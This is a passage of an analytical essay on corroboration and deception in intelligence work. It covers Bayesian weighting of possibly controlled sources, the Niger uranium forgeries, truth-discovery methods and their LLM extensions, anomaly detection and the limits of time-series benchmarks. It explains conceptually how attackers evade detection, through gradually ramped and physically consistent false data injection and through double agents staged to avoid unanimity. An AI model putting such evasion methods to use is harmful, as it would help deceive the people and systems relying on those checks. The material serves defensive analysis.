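| **4** | 256 | 97% | 2.22 | 19.8% | 89% |
| **10** | about 1 million | over 99.99% | 1.32 | 12.8% | 97% |

The third source's agreement makes the claim slightly less likely. Honest sources sometimes miss launchers that are there, so a long run of agreement is more likely if the sources are controlled than if they are honest, and reports from controlled sources carry no information about the depot.

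If three sources confirm the launchers and a fourth denies them, the probability is 64 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent when all four agree. In this model controlled sources never disagree, so the opponent cannot be in control if one source dissents. The joint ratio is then (0.8<sup>3</sup> × 0.2) / (0.2<sup>3</sup> × 0.8), or 16.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. Using rates from earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. They also assumed that one line-up in 100 is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent after three unanimous witnesses and falls to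 about 59 per cent by the tenth. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five witnesses.

*Too good to be true* connects this with a passage in the Talmud under which a defendant whom all the judges condemned went free. A statistics blog's reply with the same title accepts that the mathematics is somewhat relevant to real problems, but objects that the paper contains no data on actual line-ups and probably assumes independence. One commenter adds that witnesses can all make the same mistake without any misconduct, for instance because they all noticed the culprit's blond hair. Another disputes the paper's reading of the Talmud, and a third doubts that any line-up has enough witnesses for the effect to matter.

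The objection about data applies to intelligence too, since nobody can measure the chance that an opponent controls a given set of sources. The result is also sensitive to that chance. If it is 1 per cent, the joint ratio rises until the fourth source, where it reaches about 36. Four independent sources would give 256.

A careful opponent could also avoid suspicious unanimity, as Britain's Twenty Committee tried to do with its double agents. If an opponent lets each controlled source fail to confirm the claim 20 per cent of the time, as an honest source would, further agreement no longer lowers the joint ratio. The ratio instead rises towards 4, because a 25 per cent chance of control limits it to 1 / 0.25. However many sources agree, the probability of the claim never gets above 31 per cent. This limit matters more for intelligence work than the paradox about unanimity, because it holds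 even when the opponent adds some disagreement.

Gunn and colleagues point out two conditions that change the outcome. If biased tests still carry a little information, confidence falls at first but eventually recovers as results accumulate. And if bias is more common when the claim is false, signs of bias count against the claim. An opponent has more reason to organise support for a lie than for a secret he wants to keep. Suppose the chance of control is 25 per cent if the launchers are not there but only 5 per cent if they are. The joint ratio falls just below 1 at the seventh agreeing source, so after seven unanimous reports the analyst has slightly less reason to believe the launchers are there than he had before any reports arrived.

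### The Niger uranium forgeries

Agreement can also mislead when nobody controls the sources, because intelligence services pass reports to each other. A set of forged documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq reached American officials by several routes. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* gives the dates.

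| Date | Apparent source | Actual origin |
|---|---|---|
| **15 October 2001** | The CIA reports that Niger has agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq | A foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's |
| **5 February 2002** | The CIA reports more details, including a supposed "verbatim text" of the agreement | The same service |
| **12 February 2002** | The DIA reports a sale of 500 tons | The CIA's second report |
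| **25 March 2002** | The CIA issues a third report | The same service |
| **22 November 2002** | A French foreign ministry official says that France has information it regards as true | The same forgeries, as the United States learned in March 2003 |

If a program treated these five items as independent and gave each a ratio of 4, it would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a 10 per cent chance to more than 99 per cent. Counting them correctly as one report would raise it to 31 per cent. Once the service knew the documents were forgeries, the probability should have returned to 10 per cent, unless other evidence supported the claim.

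Some officials did trace the claim to its origin. When Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the DIA's report, the CIA's weapons centre replied that the information came "exclusively" from one foreign service and lacked crucial details. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* traces the CIA's second report to the same service as the first, though the second looked stronger because it was more detailed. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged the whole story not credible in March 2002.

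In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to collect independent evidence. He thought a sale of uranium to Iraq was highly doubtful, because foreign companies ran the mines under international monitoring. He also reported that a former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and suspected that it wanted uranium, although the subject never came up. According to *Niger Conclusions*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, most analysts thought Wilson's account made the original claim more credible, while the State Department's analysts thought it supported their doubts. The two groups disagreed about the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule cannot settle that disagreement, because analysts have to choose the ratio before they can apply the rule.

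The documents themselves reached the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, through an Italian journalist. The State Department's bureau warned other agencies that they might be fakes, but the Senate committee found that CIA and DIA analysts still did not examine them carefully enough to see the obvious problems. One document mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, received the American material a week later and told the United States on 3 March that the documents were forgeries.

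Britain has always said that it had other evidence. Lord Butler's official inquiry found in 2004 that the British intelligence came from "several different sources" and was credible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. Britain has not published that evidence, and the Arms Control Association doubts that it would prove the claim. An IAEA spokesman said in 2004 that the agency had received no evidence that seemed independent of the forgeries. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Britain had real corroboration or another version of the same story. The French position is also unclear. The foreign ministry official called the information true, but another French official told the newspaper, in *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence*, that his country's experts had found the claim in Bush's speech "totally crazy" because they saw nothing to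 back it up.

Secrecy makes circular reporting hard to prevent. Services hide their sources even from allies, so two reports that both cite "a foreign government service" may share an origin. Software can easily link the DIA's report to the CIA's if one cites the other, but it cannot link a French assessment to an Italian one if neither names the documents behind it. An examination of the original papers finally exposed the story, and American agencies could have done that four months earlier.

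The false claim also persisted after the forgeries were exposed. When the Senate committee reported in July 2004, neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction outside its own organization.

### Estimating sources and claims together

When many sources report on many subjects, software can use the pattern of agreement to estimate together how reliable each source is and which claims are true. Methods that do this are called truth discovery. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979, for doctors who disagreed about the same patients. TruthFinder applied a related idea to conflicting websites in 2007. Both methods repeatedly use estimates of source reliability to judge which claims are probably true, then use those judgments to update the reliability estimates.

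In a small example of the loop, five sources report whether there are launchers at six depots, and the program has no confirmed answer for any depot.

| Depot | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **2** | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **3** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **4** | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
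| **5** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **6** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | **No** | **Yes** |

The program begins by accepting the majority answer for each depot. A and B each agree with the majority five times out of six, and C, D and E each agree four times. The program treats those shares as the sources' accuracy and assumes that a source is equally likely to be wrong whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". It therefore gives A and B each a likelihood ratio of (5/6) / (1/6), or 5, and the other three each get (4/6) / (2/6), or 2.

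It then recalculates every answer. At depot 6, A and B contribute 5 × 5, or 25, in favour of launchers, while C, D and E contribute 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, against, so the answer changes to "yes". On the next round A and B have a perfect record, while C, D and E are right only half the time, no better than chance. Nothing changes after that. If A and B really are the better sources, the method has corrected an error that a simple vote would have made.

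Now suppose that D and E copy every answer from C, who is wrong about depots 1, 2 and 6. Together they outvote A and B whenever the two sides disagree. The program then rates C, D and E as perfect and A and B as no better than chance, so on the next round it ignores its only honest sources. Three double agents with one controller would have the same effect, even if none of them saw another's reports.

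Copy detection relies on shared mistakes. Agreement on true answers is weak evidence of copying, because accurate sources often agree by both being right. If two independent sources are each right 90 per cent of the time, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions. If one copies the other, both will be right on 90 per cent. Agreement on a true answer therefore favours copying by a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.81, or about 1.1. Shared errors are much stronger evidence. Suppose each source gives a number of launchers and ten wrong numbers are equally likely. Two independent sources who are both wrong will give the same number one time in ten, and three times running only once in 1,000, whereas a copier will repeat the other source's number every time. The program can then count the copies as one source. If C, D and E get a single vote between them, A and B win at depots 1, 2 and 6.

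But the program needs a way to identify which answers are mistakes. Once C and his copies form the majority, their shared errors appear correct, and A and B appear to have made the same three errors. The program might even flag A and B as copying from each other. Methods of this kind therefore estimate copying and truth together, and a bad starting point can lead to a bad result. A few certain answers help a great deal, because if an officer has visited depots 1 and 2, the program can use those findings to detect that C, D and E were wrong about both in the same way.

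A competent opponent would avoid leaving that evidence. He could give each double agent different harmless errors, so that the only error they share is the lie that matters. He could also let them be accurate about everything else. Some truth-discovery methods estimate a source's reliability separately for each subject. One is DART, which *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison. This would help with a clerk who knows about deliveries but only repeats gossip about politics, but not with a double agent who tells the truth about 20 depots and lies about the 21st.

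Truth discovery also needs a lot of overlapping information. The data in that comparison include lists of book authors from 894 online sources, and departure and arrival times for more than 1,200 flights from 38 sources. Secret reporting provides much less overlap. The three sources who seemed to confirm Curveball's story supplied one report each, so no method could have estimated their reliability from how often they agreed with other sources. The notice that one of them was a fabricator was more useful than such an estimate would have been.

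### Adding language models

Older truth-discovery programs need claims arranged in tables, but intelligence reports are written in prose. Language models can extract the claims, recognise that "three launchers" and "a trio of missile vehicles" mean the same thing, and compare claims across reports. But the models also introduce errors. *CoVer* (2026) collects earlier findings that models favour what they learned in training, prefer text they generated themselves to correct documents, and sometimes detect a contradiction but then choose one piece of evidence arbitrarily.

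*CoVer*'s remedy is to determine which side each piece of evidence supports and then look for a consensus, instead of estimating how credible the sources are. That suits a fact-checker with plenty of unconnected evidence. An intelligence service would be exposed to the weakness in the last example, because three copies of a false report would count as a consensus.

Asking a model to judge the sources first may not add much. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a measure of how models handle contradictory documents. The measure treats all documents as equally trustworthy, but in a small trial the researchers had a model assess each document's trustworthiness before it rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The score for gpt-oss-20b rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The researchers call this gain modest and see it as a reason for further work. The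 starting score of 85 also left limited room to improve.

*CauTion* (2026) weights a language model by its measured accuracy instead of by what it reports about its own reliability. The task is to work out from data which things cause which. Where several conventional algorithms agree, the researchers treat their answer as true and use it to test the language model. They estimate each algorithm's accuracy by comparing it with the others. This requires no human labelling, which would be a great advantage for an intelligence service that seldom learns the truth. But like the depot example, the method tacitly assumes that the majority is usually right, so algorithms that share a flaw would be rated as accurate because they agree on the same wrong answers.

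AI systems can share errors as well. If a service gives the clerk's report to nine language models and all nine accept it, it has nine opinions about one piece of evidence. Even as opinions, they are worth fewer than nine. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) adapts truth discovery to AI agents whose answers depend on one another, and cites a study with the telling title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. A standard formula shows how nine can shrink to two. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation *r*, then *n* judges are worth this many independent ones:

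effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of about 0.44 between them provide about as much evidence as two independent judges. Correlations of that size would not be surprising, because models from different companies train on much of the same public text.

Slowness is a further problem. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery and copy detection repeatedly recalculate everything together until the answers settle. A team of AI agents that shares one memory has to decide at once whether to save a new claim. The paper's system, CRT, therefore uses simpler rules. It records each claim's source in a chain of entries that reveals later tampering, keeps a separate trust score for each subject, and ignores models' stated confidence. The paper also discusses withholding a decision when the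 evidence is too weak, which reduces coverage but avoids errors.

An intelligence service could use both approaches. A fast rule could mark the clerk's report "one origin, unconfirmed" when it arrives, and a slower program could look for copying overnight. Someone could act on the report before that search finishes, so a system that drafts a list of targets every few minutes would need to check the mark each time.

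### People and sensors as checks on each other

Agreement is the strongest evidence when the sources would fail for different reasons, which is why it helps to combine human reports with images and intercepted signals. In the example of the clerk, with a 25 per cent chance that an opponent controls him, his report alone has a ratio of 2.13. Adding a second human source whom the same opponent might control would raise the ratio to 2.61, for a probability of 22.5 per cent. If a satellite image with an independent ratio of 4 supports him instead, the joint ratio is 2.13 × 4, or about 8.5, and the probability is 49 per cent.

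That calculation assumes that the opponent controls only people. If the security service that runs the clerk also parks dummies in the depot whenever it has him report launchers, it controls the image too. The joint ratio then goes back to 2.61, the same as with a second human source. The Allies arranged this kind of false agreement in 1944, when they used dummy landing craft to support their double agents' reports. An analyst therefore has to ask who could have arranged both pieces of evidence. A system that only counts "human" and "imagery" as two kinds of source will miss the possibility that one opponent controls both.

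Sensors can also share a weakness. Two receivers that take their time from the same satellite navigation signal will both be wrong if someone spoofs that signal. An image analyst who has read the clerk's report may see launchers in a blurred shape that he would otherwise have called lorries. The service can avoid this bias by having someone interpret the image before reading the report, or by running a classifier that never receives the text.

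In Mulligan's example of ten fake telephone calls for every real one, human and technical collection each supply what the other lacks. The intercept records the words but doesn't show whether the call is genuine, while an agent may know that a call took place but not what was said. Mulligan claims only that the agent "can help identify" the real calls, which leaves room for other checks, such as whether the speaker was where the call placed him.

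The agent would have to be very accurate. The odds that a given call is real start at 1 to 10. Suppose he recognises 95 per cent of real calls and accepts 5 per cent of fakes, so that he is 19 times as likely to accept a real call as a fake one. A call he judges genuine then has a 66 per cent chance of being real. To reach 90 per cent, he would need a ratio of 90 instead of 19. Few agents could know so much about other people's telephone calls, and one who did would be unusually exposed.

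Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues more broadly for what he calls ground truth, or first-hand observation by people on the spot. He expects AI agents to fill the internet with invented people, news reports and satellite images, corrupting the public information that military planners use to understand civilian populations. He wants the American military to use its own AI to detect fakes and to feed its systems regular, structured reports from people in the field. Soldiers have long had the job of passing on raw observations, but Krohley wants them to interpret what they see as well, with academics working beside them.

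Structured reports would suit truth discovery, because observers who answer the same questions about the same places produce the overlap the method needs. But Krohley does not test whether such reports make a system's output more accurate, and he runs a consultancy that specialises in intelligence analysis. He also mainly wants to know why a population supports an armed group or how a network recovers after an attack. Unlike in the depot example, two honest observers may disagree on such questions without either having made a factual mistake. Much of what a soldier reports also comes from local people, who have interests of their own.

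An article in The Cipher Brief also argues for human sources because they can reveal a leader's intentions or what happens inside a computer network with no outside connection. It follows Mulligan's argument almost point for point, so it adds little as a second opinion.

An opponent can control human sources too. Mulligan accepts that human intelligence is not immune to AI-driven disinformation, but argues that it will not be overwhelmed, as technical collection might be. This is plausible as a point about quantity, because a computer can produce another thousand fake calls with almost no effort, whereas a convincing double agent takes officers, time and real secrets to run. A service can also question a human source and watch how he answers over several years.

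The argument is weaker when the service relies on one agent to sort real calls from fakes. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the opponent controls this agent, and that in this case he accepts every fake and rejects every real call. The chance that he accepts a call is then 71 per cent if it is real (0.75 × 0.95) and 29 per cent if it is fake (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25). The ratio of these chances falls from 19 to about 2.5, and the probability that a call he accepts is real drops from 66 to 20 per cent. The opponent would need to turn only this agent to decide which intercepts the service believes. The service would be safer using several agents in different ministries who do not know of each other, and comparing their answers on calls it can verify without them.

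## Can anomaly detection separate a lie, a fault and a real surprise?

When a service has only one sensor watching a place, it cannot check that sensor against another, but software can still compare each new reading with what earlier readings predict. This is anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of data that depart from a model of normal behaviour.

### The residual test

Suppose a receiver measures the depot's radio traffic each day, in transmissions per hour. A model predicts 100 and the receiver records 106. The difference, 6, is the residual. Whether 6 is large depends on how much the readings usually vary, so the test divides the squared residual by the variance, which is the average squared size of the ordinary errors. If the variance is 4:

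test value = residual<sup>2</sup> / variance = 36 / 4 = 9

When ordinary errors follow a bell curve, the test value exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so software with that threshold flags the reading. A service with 1,000 such receivers would also get about 50 false alarms on a day when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold to 6.63 would cut the false alarms to about ten, but it would let through errors of up to 5.1, instead of 3.9.

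The test value doesn't depend on the cause of the residual. A new unit may have arrived at the depot, a faulty receiver may be counting some transmissions twice, or the enemy may be broadcasting dummy traffic. A reading of 106 gives a test value of 9 in all three cases.

### How slow change escapes

The residual test can miss slow change, just as the model retrained every week missed the drifting receiver. Suppose the model moves its estimate by half the residual after each reading, and the readings begin to rise by 0.2 a day while the real traffic stays at 100. The first residual is 0.2, the next is 0.3, and they level off at 0.4, where the daily correction equals the daily rise. The test value is then 0.4<sup>2</sup> / 4, or 0.04, about a hundredth of the threshold. After 100 days the estimate is 19.8 too high and the software has raised no alarm. If the readings had risen by the full 20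 in one day, the test value would have been 100.

Anomaly detection can miss false data that are introduced gradually. Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2019), in *Can Predictive Filters Detect Gradually Ramping False Data Injection Attacks Against PMUs?*, simulated a power grid whose instruments report 30 times a second. One program predicted each voltage from the last three readings, and another from the last five. Both caught false data that appeared suddenly, even when the change was only about 0.2 per cent of the normal voltage. Neither caught the same false data when they grew over five minutes. The largest error shown was about 1.4 per cent of normal voltage, and spreading it over 9,000 readings made each step roughly a sixtieth of the ordinary noise. By the end of the five minutes, the gradual attack had produced the same false readings as the sudden one, and acting on them would have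 overloaded one power line by 30 per cent.

A model that updates more slowly is harder to mislead. If the estimate in the depot example moved by only a twentieth of each residual, the software would flag the creeping readings on day 77, when they were about 15 too high. But it would also take longer to adjust to real changes. After a real jump of 10, it would raise an alarm for 19 days in a row, compared with two for the faster model.

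Another remedy is to add up evidence over many readings. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) describes such a test, which looks for spoofing in the drift of a receiver's clock. In the depot example, 100 residuals of about 0.4 add up to 40. The variance of the sum is 100 × 4, or 400, so the test value is 1,600 / 400, or 4, just enough for an alarm. An enemy can respond by changing the readings more slowly. At 0.1 a day, the sum would take about 380 days to reach the threshold, and by then the readings would be 38 too high, a larger error than the faster drift would have produced before the alarm.

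Comparing the readings with a source the enemy cannot alter works better. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with false satellite signals that shift a car's apparent position a little at a time, so that each position looks plausible. The proposed detector compares the distance the car has moved according to satellite navigation with the distance according to its own motion sensors, which the false signals do not affect.

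Even the simple test limits how far a liar can move the estimate with each reading. In the depot example, with a threshold of 3.84, an unflagged reading can move it by at most 1.96, so an enemy who wants to shift it by 20 needs at least 11 readings. Sending that many may take long enough for other evidence to arrive, if someone is collecting it.

### Voting among sensors

When several sensors observe the same target, software can compare their readings with each other as well as with past readings. If three receivers put a transmitter at 40, 40 and 46 degrees, the average is 42, but the median, or middle value, is 40 and stays there however wrong the third receiver is.

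Suppose three receivers each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong on a given day, independently of the others. At least two will be wrong on about one day in 3,400. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance each day that a single cause, such as a bad software update, shifts at least two of them in the same way, the majority will be wrong on about one day in 190. Adding two more receivers would hardly help if the same update reached them.

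Comparing sensors could have revealed the error on the Boeing 737 MAX, but it can also give the wrong answer, as it did on a Lufthansa Airbus A321. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes how two of the plane's three angle-of-attack sensors stuck in flight. They reported 4.5 degrees when the limit was 4.2, so the flight computer lowered the nose. The third sensor was working, but the computer disregarded it because its program treated two similar values as correct. According to the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, the crew stopped the descent after about a minute and later landed safely.

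In 2008, water from rinsing an Airbus A320 froze in two of its angle-of-attack sensors. The crew did not know this when they began low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude near Perpignan, France. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that French investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training for such flights.

Voting becomes even harder when a participant can give different people different answers. A relay station under enemy control might report three launchers to one headquarters and none to another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, agreement despite *f* participants who can lie arbitrarily requires at least 3*f* + 1 participants in total, or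 four for one liar and seven for two.

In the case of three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, one lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The messages are the same in both cases, so no rule lets the first lieutenant determine which happened. With a fourth general, he receives another report of the order, so a single liar can no longer produce a tie.

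If everyone is sure to receive the same readings, 2*f* + 1 sensors are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones, because the median always falls within the range of the honest readings. Unforgeable signatures also remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport his commander's order. An intelligence service could sign its sensor data for the same reason. But the proof guarantees only that the loyal generals will agree, and they could still agree on a mistake.

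### False data that fit the equations

Readings from different places can be checked against each other if a physical law connects them. Ignoring losses, the power flowing into a simple junction must equal the power flowing out. The readings below are invented for a junction with one line in and two lines out.

| | Inflow | Outflow 1 | Outflow 2 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True readings** | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
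| **One false meter** | 100 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| **Two false meters that fit each other** | 110 | 70 | 40 | 0 |

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the last row holds for whole grids. In a simplified, linear model, the readings depend on the state of the grid as follows:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, e is the list of errors, and H is a table of numbers that describes how the grid is connected. The control centre finds the state x̂ that fits the readings best, and its residual is z − Hx̂. Now suppose that false data change the readings by Hc, which is exactly how they would change if the state really had shifted by c. The best-fitting state becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

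(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false data cancel out, so any reading that would have passed before still passes, however large c is. In a simulated grid of 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, falsifying ten meters was usually enough to set one chosen quantity to a false value.

The proof assumes a well-informed attacker. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that the attacker would need the grid's current layout, which changes often and normally only control centres have. The attacker would also have to tamper with meters in guarded places, and experienced operators might still notice something odd. The paper's linear model is also less accurate for large grids.

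Later work has weakened some of these reassurances. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) studied simulated grids of 14 to 200 junctions using the more realistic nonlinear equations. In their account, a residual measures the distance between a set of readings and the nearest set that physical laws allow. False readings close enough to an allowed set will pass, however they were produced, and an attacker can learn enough of the pattern from past data without knowing the grid's exact layout. They conclude that grids need other defences alongside consistency checks.

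A decoy produces this consistency automatically. If an enemy leaves a working radio in an empty field, the bearings from three receivers will cross neatly in that field. The residual is small because there is a transmitter there, even though it doesn't belong to a missile unit.

The main reply to Liu, Ning and Reiter is to protect some measurements from the attacker. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such false data in the linear model. A basic set has just enough measurements to determine every unknown. At the junction above, it contains two of the three meters, because an attacker who can change only the third will always cause a mismatch. In the grid with 1,122 meters, it would contain about 300, which would cost far less to protect than all of them but is still a lot of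 meters to secure.

Direct measurement is another possibility. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) points out that an attacker cannot corrupt the estimate for a junction if a secured instrument measures its state directly. But securing these instruments takes more than physical protection, because they get their time from satellite navigation, and Chu and colleagues mention spoofing that signal as one way to falsify their readings from outside.

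An observation that the enemy cannot arrange, such as an officer's own look inside the sheds, would be the depot's equivalent of a protected meter. An intelligence service rarely has one, let alone a complete basic set. It also has no law as firm as the one for electricity. More fuel deliveries usually mean more vehicles, but a commander can order fuel he doesn't need.

### What the benchmarks measure

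Researchers have had trouble measuring progress in detecting anomalies in time series, which are readings taken in sequence. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found four defects in the most popular test collections: many anomalies were too easy to detect, some records contained far too many of them, some labels were wrong, and anomalies tended to come near the end of a record, where a machine had run until it failed. They solved 316 of the 367 series in a widely cited Yahoo collection, or 86.1 per cent, with a single line of code for each. Elaborate neural networks had achieved similar results on the same data.

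The scoring was often generous too. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flagged any reading within an anomaly got credit for detecting the whole anomaly. If an anomaly lasts 100 readings, a program that flags 2 per cent of readings at random has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of them. Researchers showed in 2022 that random scores could match the best detectors under this rule, according to *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026).

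Researchers then adopted stricter scores, and Lyu tested whether random detectors could still do well on them. He used 250 series from the UCR archive, which Wu and Keogh had created to replace the flawed collections. The next table gives the share of series on which random detectors reached at least 90 per cent of the best real detector's score.

| Scoring method | One random run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
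|---|---|---|---|
| **Affiliation-F1**, which gives credit for near misses | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| **VUS-ROC**, which compares detections with the false alarm rate | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| **VUS-PR**, which looks at how many flagged readings are real anomalies | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Reporting only the best of several random runs does little to raise VUS-PR, because anomalies are rare. In a typical UCR series they make up 0.34 per cent of the readings, so about 99.7 per cent of a random detector's flags are false however often someone reruns it. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) argues that point adjustment and affiliation-F1 often give random predictions the highest scores. Lyu's results fully support this for point adjustment, but most of the problem with affiliation-F1 comes from reporting only the best of several runs.

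Evaluation practice is improving. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* uses 314 series from the UCR archive and a newer collection, TSB-AD, whose developers recommend VUS-PR as the main score. *PaAno* (2026) also uses TSB-AD because the collection corrects many faulty labels. It also drops point adjustment. But good data remain scarce. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) cites an overview in which all but four of the datasets were synthetic.

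A detector with an excellent score on these collections might still be little use at the depot. Each UCR series contains exactly one anomaly, so the program only has to locate it, whereas an intelligence service doesn't know whether there is one. The tests also label data only as normal or anomalous, so a program can get full marks without separating a lie from a fault.

### An early test with feints

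DARPA tested software against deliberate deception in 2005. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two series of war games set in a simulated city. In some games the Blue commander received predictions from a program called RAID, and in others from a staff of four experienced people. The five experienced players who controlled the Red force did not know whether Blue was using RAID or the staff.

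Red attempted nine feints, movements meant to draw attention away from its real plan. The software identified four and the staff three, so both missed more than half. Ownby and Kott say the difference between them was not statistically significant. These counts would be more useful with the number of false alarms, since a program that called every movement a feint would have found all nine.

The games were also much easier than real intelligence work. Each side had complete and accurate information about the position, strength and movement of every unit, "much like a chess game". The organisers planned to cut the initial information to about a quarter in the next phase.

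Ownby and Kott call a feint a "subtle behavior anomaly", but in these games no reading was false, and Red's teams were where the screen showed them. RAID had to infer their purpose, partly by weighing what Red would give up to attempt a deception against what it would gain if the deception worked. A residual test makes no such comparison. RAID beat the staff more clearly at predicting where Red's teams would go, with about half the staff's average error, so predicting movement and recognising a trick seem to be different skills.

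### Good lies and true surprises

Anomaly detection measures how unusual a report is. Skilled liars, like the double agents of 1944, try to make their reports look normal, but a true report of something new can look suspicious, as the Cambridge Five's reports did to Moscow.

Suppose an intelligence service receives 1,000 reports, and its software flags 5 per cent of the ordinary true ones. The lies are convincing enough that the software flags them at the same rate. It flags faults and true reports of something new much more often, because both look unusual.

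| Kind of report | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary and true** | 940 | 47 |
| **Planted lie** | 40 | 2 |
| **Faulty reading** | 10 | 8 |
| **True report of something new** | 10 | 9 |

If the service deletes all 66 flagged reports, it loses nine of the ten reports that contained new information. It removes most of the faults but only two of the 40 lies. Lies then make up 38 of the remaining 934 reports, or 4.1 per cent, up from 4.0 per cent before filtering.

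This limit depends on what evidence the model has. A lie about launchers would stand out if the model also had an independent photograph of the empty depot. Clumsy lies stand out even without a photograph, and a fabricator who sells sensational stories may be flagged often. The liars most likely to pass are those who know what the service already believes.

### Deleting, down-weighting or investigating

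A service has to decide what its software should do with a flagged reading. In the depot example, the software estimates radio traffic at 100 and normally moves that estimate by half of each residual. A new reading of 120 may be a momentary fault, or the traffic may really have risen to 120 because a new unit has moved in.

| What the software does with flagged readings | After one faulty reading of 120 | After a real and lasting rise to 120 |
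|---|---|---|
| **Accepts them as usual** | The estimate rises to 110 | It reaches 117.5 after three days |
| **Gives them a tenth of the usual weight** | It rises to 101 | The software flags correct readings for 32 days |
| **Deletes them** | It stays at 100 | It stays at 100 indefinitely |

Deletion works perfectly for the fault but fails badly when the change is real. After the software deletes the first correct reading, its estimate stays the same, so it deletes the next one too. The receiver's readings can't correct the estimate until traffic falls back towards 100.

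Deleting a suspect reading can also remove a correct one. Liu, Ning and Reiter describe an established practice in power grids of discarding the reading with the largest residual and repeating the test, and note that it works poorly when several bad readings are related. Suppose one receiver correctly gives a bearing of 40 degrees and two others both give 46. The average is 44, so the residuals are −4, 2 and 2. The software discards the correct reading and keeps the two wrong ones, which agree exactly.

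Giving flagged readings less weight is safer, because a real change eventually shows up in the estimate. This suits routine estimates that aren't urgent. For a warning of attack, a 32-day delay is far too long, and the delay is worst for the most important news. Down-weighting also does nothing about a lie that builds slowly, because it never triggers the flag.

Of these responses, only investigation can find the cause. Analysts can narrow it down by both testing the receiver on a signal from a known place and looking at the depot with a different kind of sensor.

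| Cause of the high reading | Receiver tested on a known signal | Satellite image of the depot |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Wrong | Nothing new |
| **Dummy radio traffic** | Correct | Nothing new |
| **Dummy traffic and dummy vehicles** | Correct | More vehicles |
| **A new unit** | Correct | More vehicles |

The last two rows are identical, so a thorough deception still looks like a real surprise. To tell them apart, the service needs evidence the enemy would find hard to fake, such as a report from a source inside the unit that has supposedly moved. The clearer rows have exceptions too, because a real unit may be camouflaged and a fault may clear before the engineer arrives.

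Checking takes time, so a service will be tempted to investigate only the reports its software flags, which makes sense for finding faults and surprises but not for finding lies. In the example with 1,000 reports, 17 of the 66 flagged reports are faults or surprises. If a check always exposes a lie, investigators would have to check about 33 flagged reports for each lie they found, but only about 25 if they picked unflagged reports at random.

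## Do human reviewers catch what the machine got wrong?

Software can pass a doubtful report to a person for a decision, but this protects against a false report only if the person can tell that something is wrong and is willing to overrule the machine. Armed forces often present that person as the final safeguard. In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

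### Automation bias in experiments

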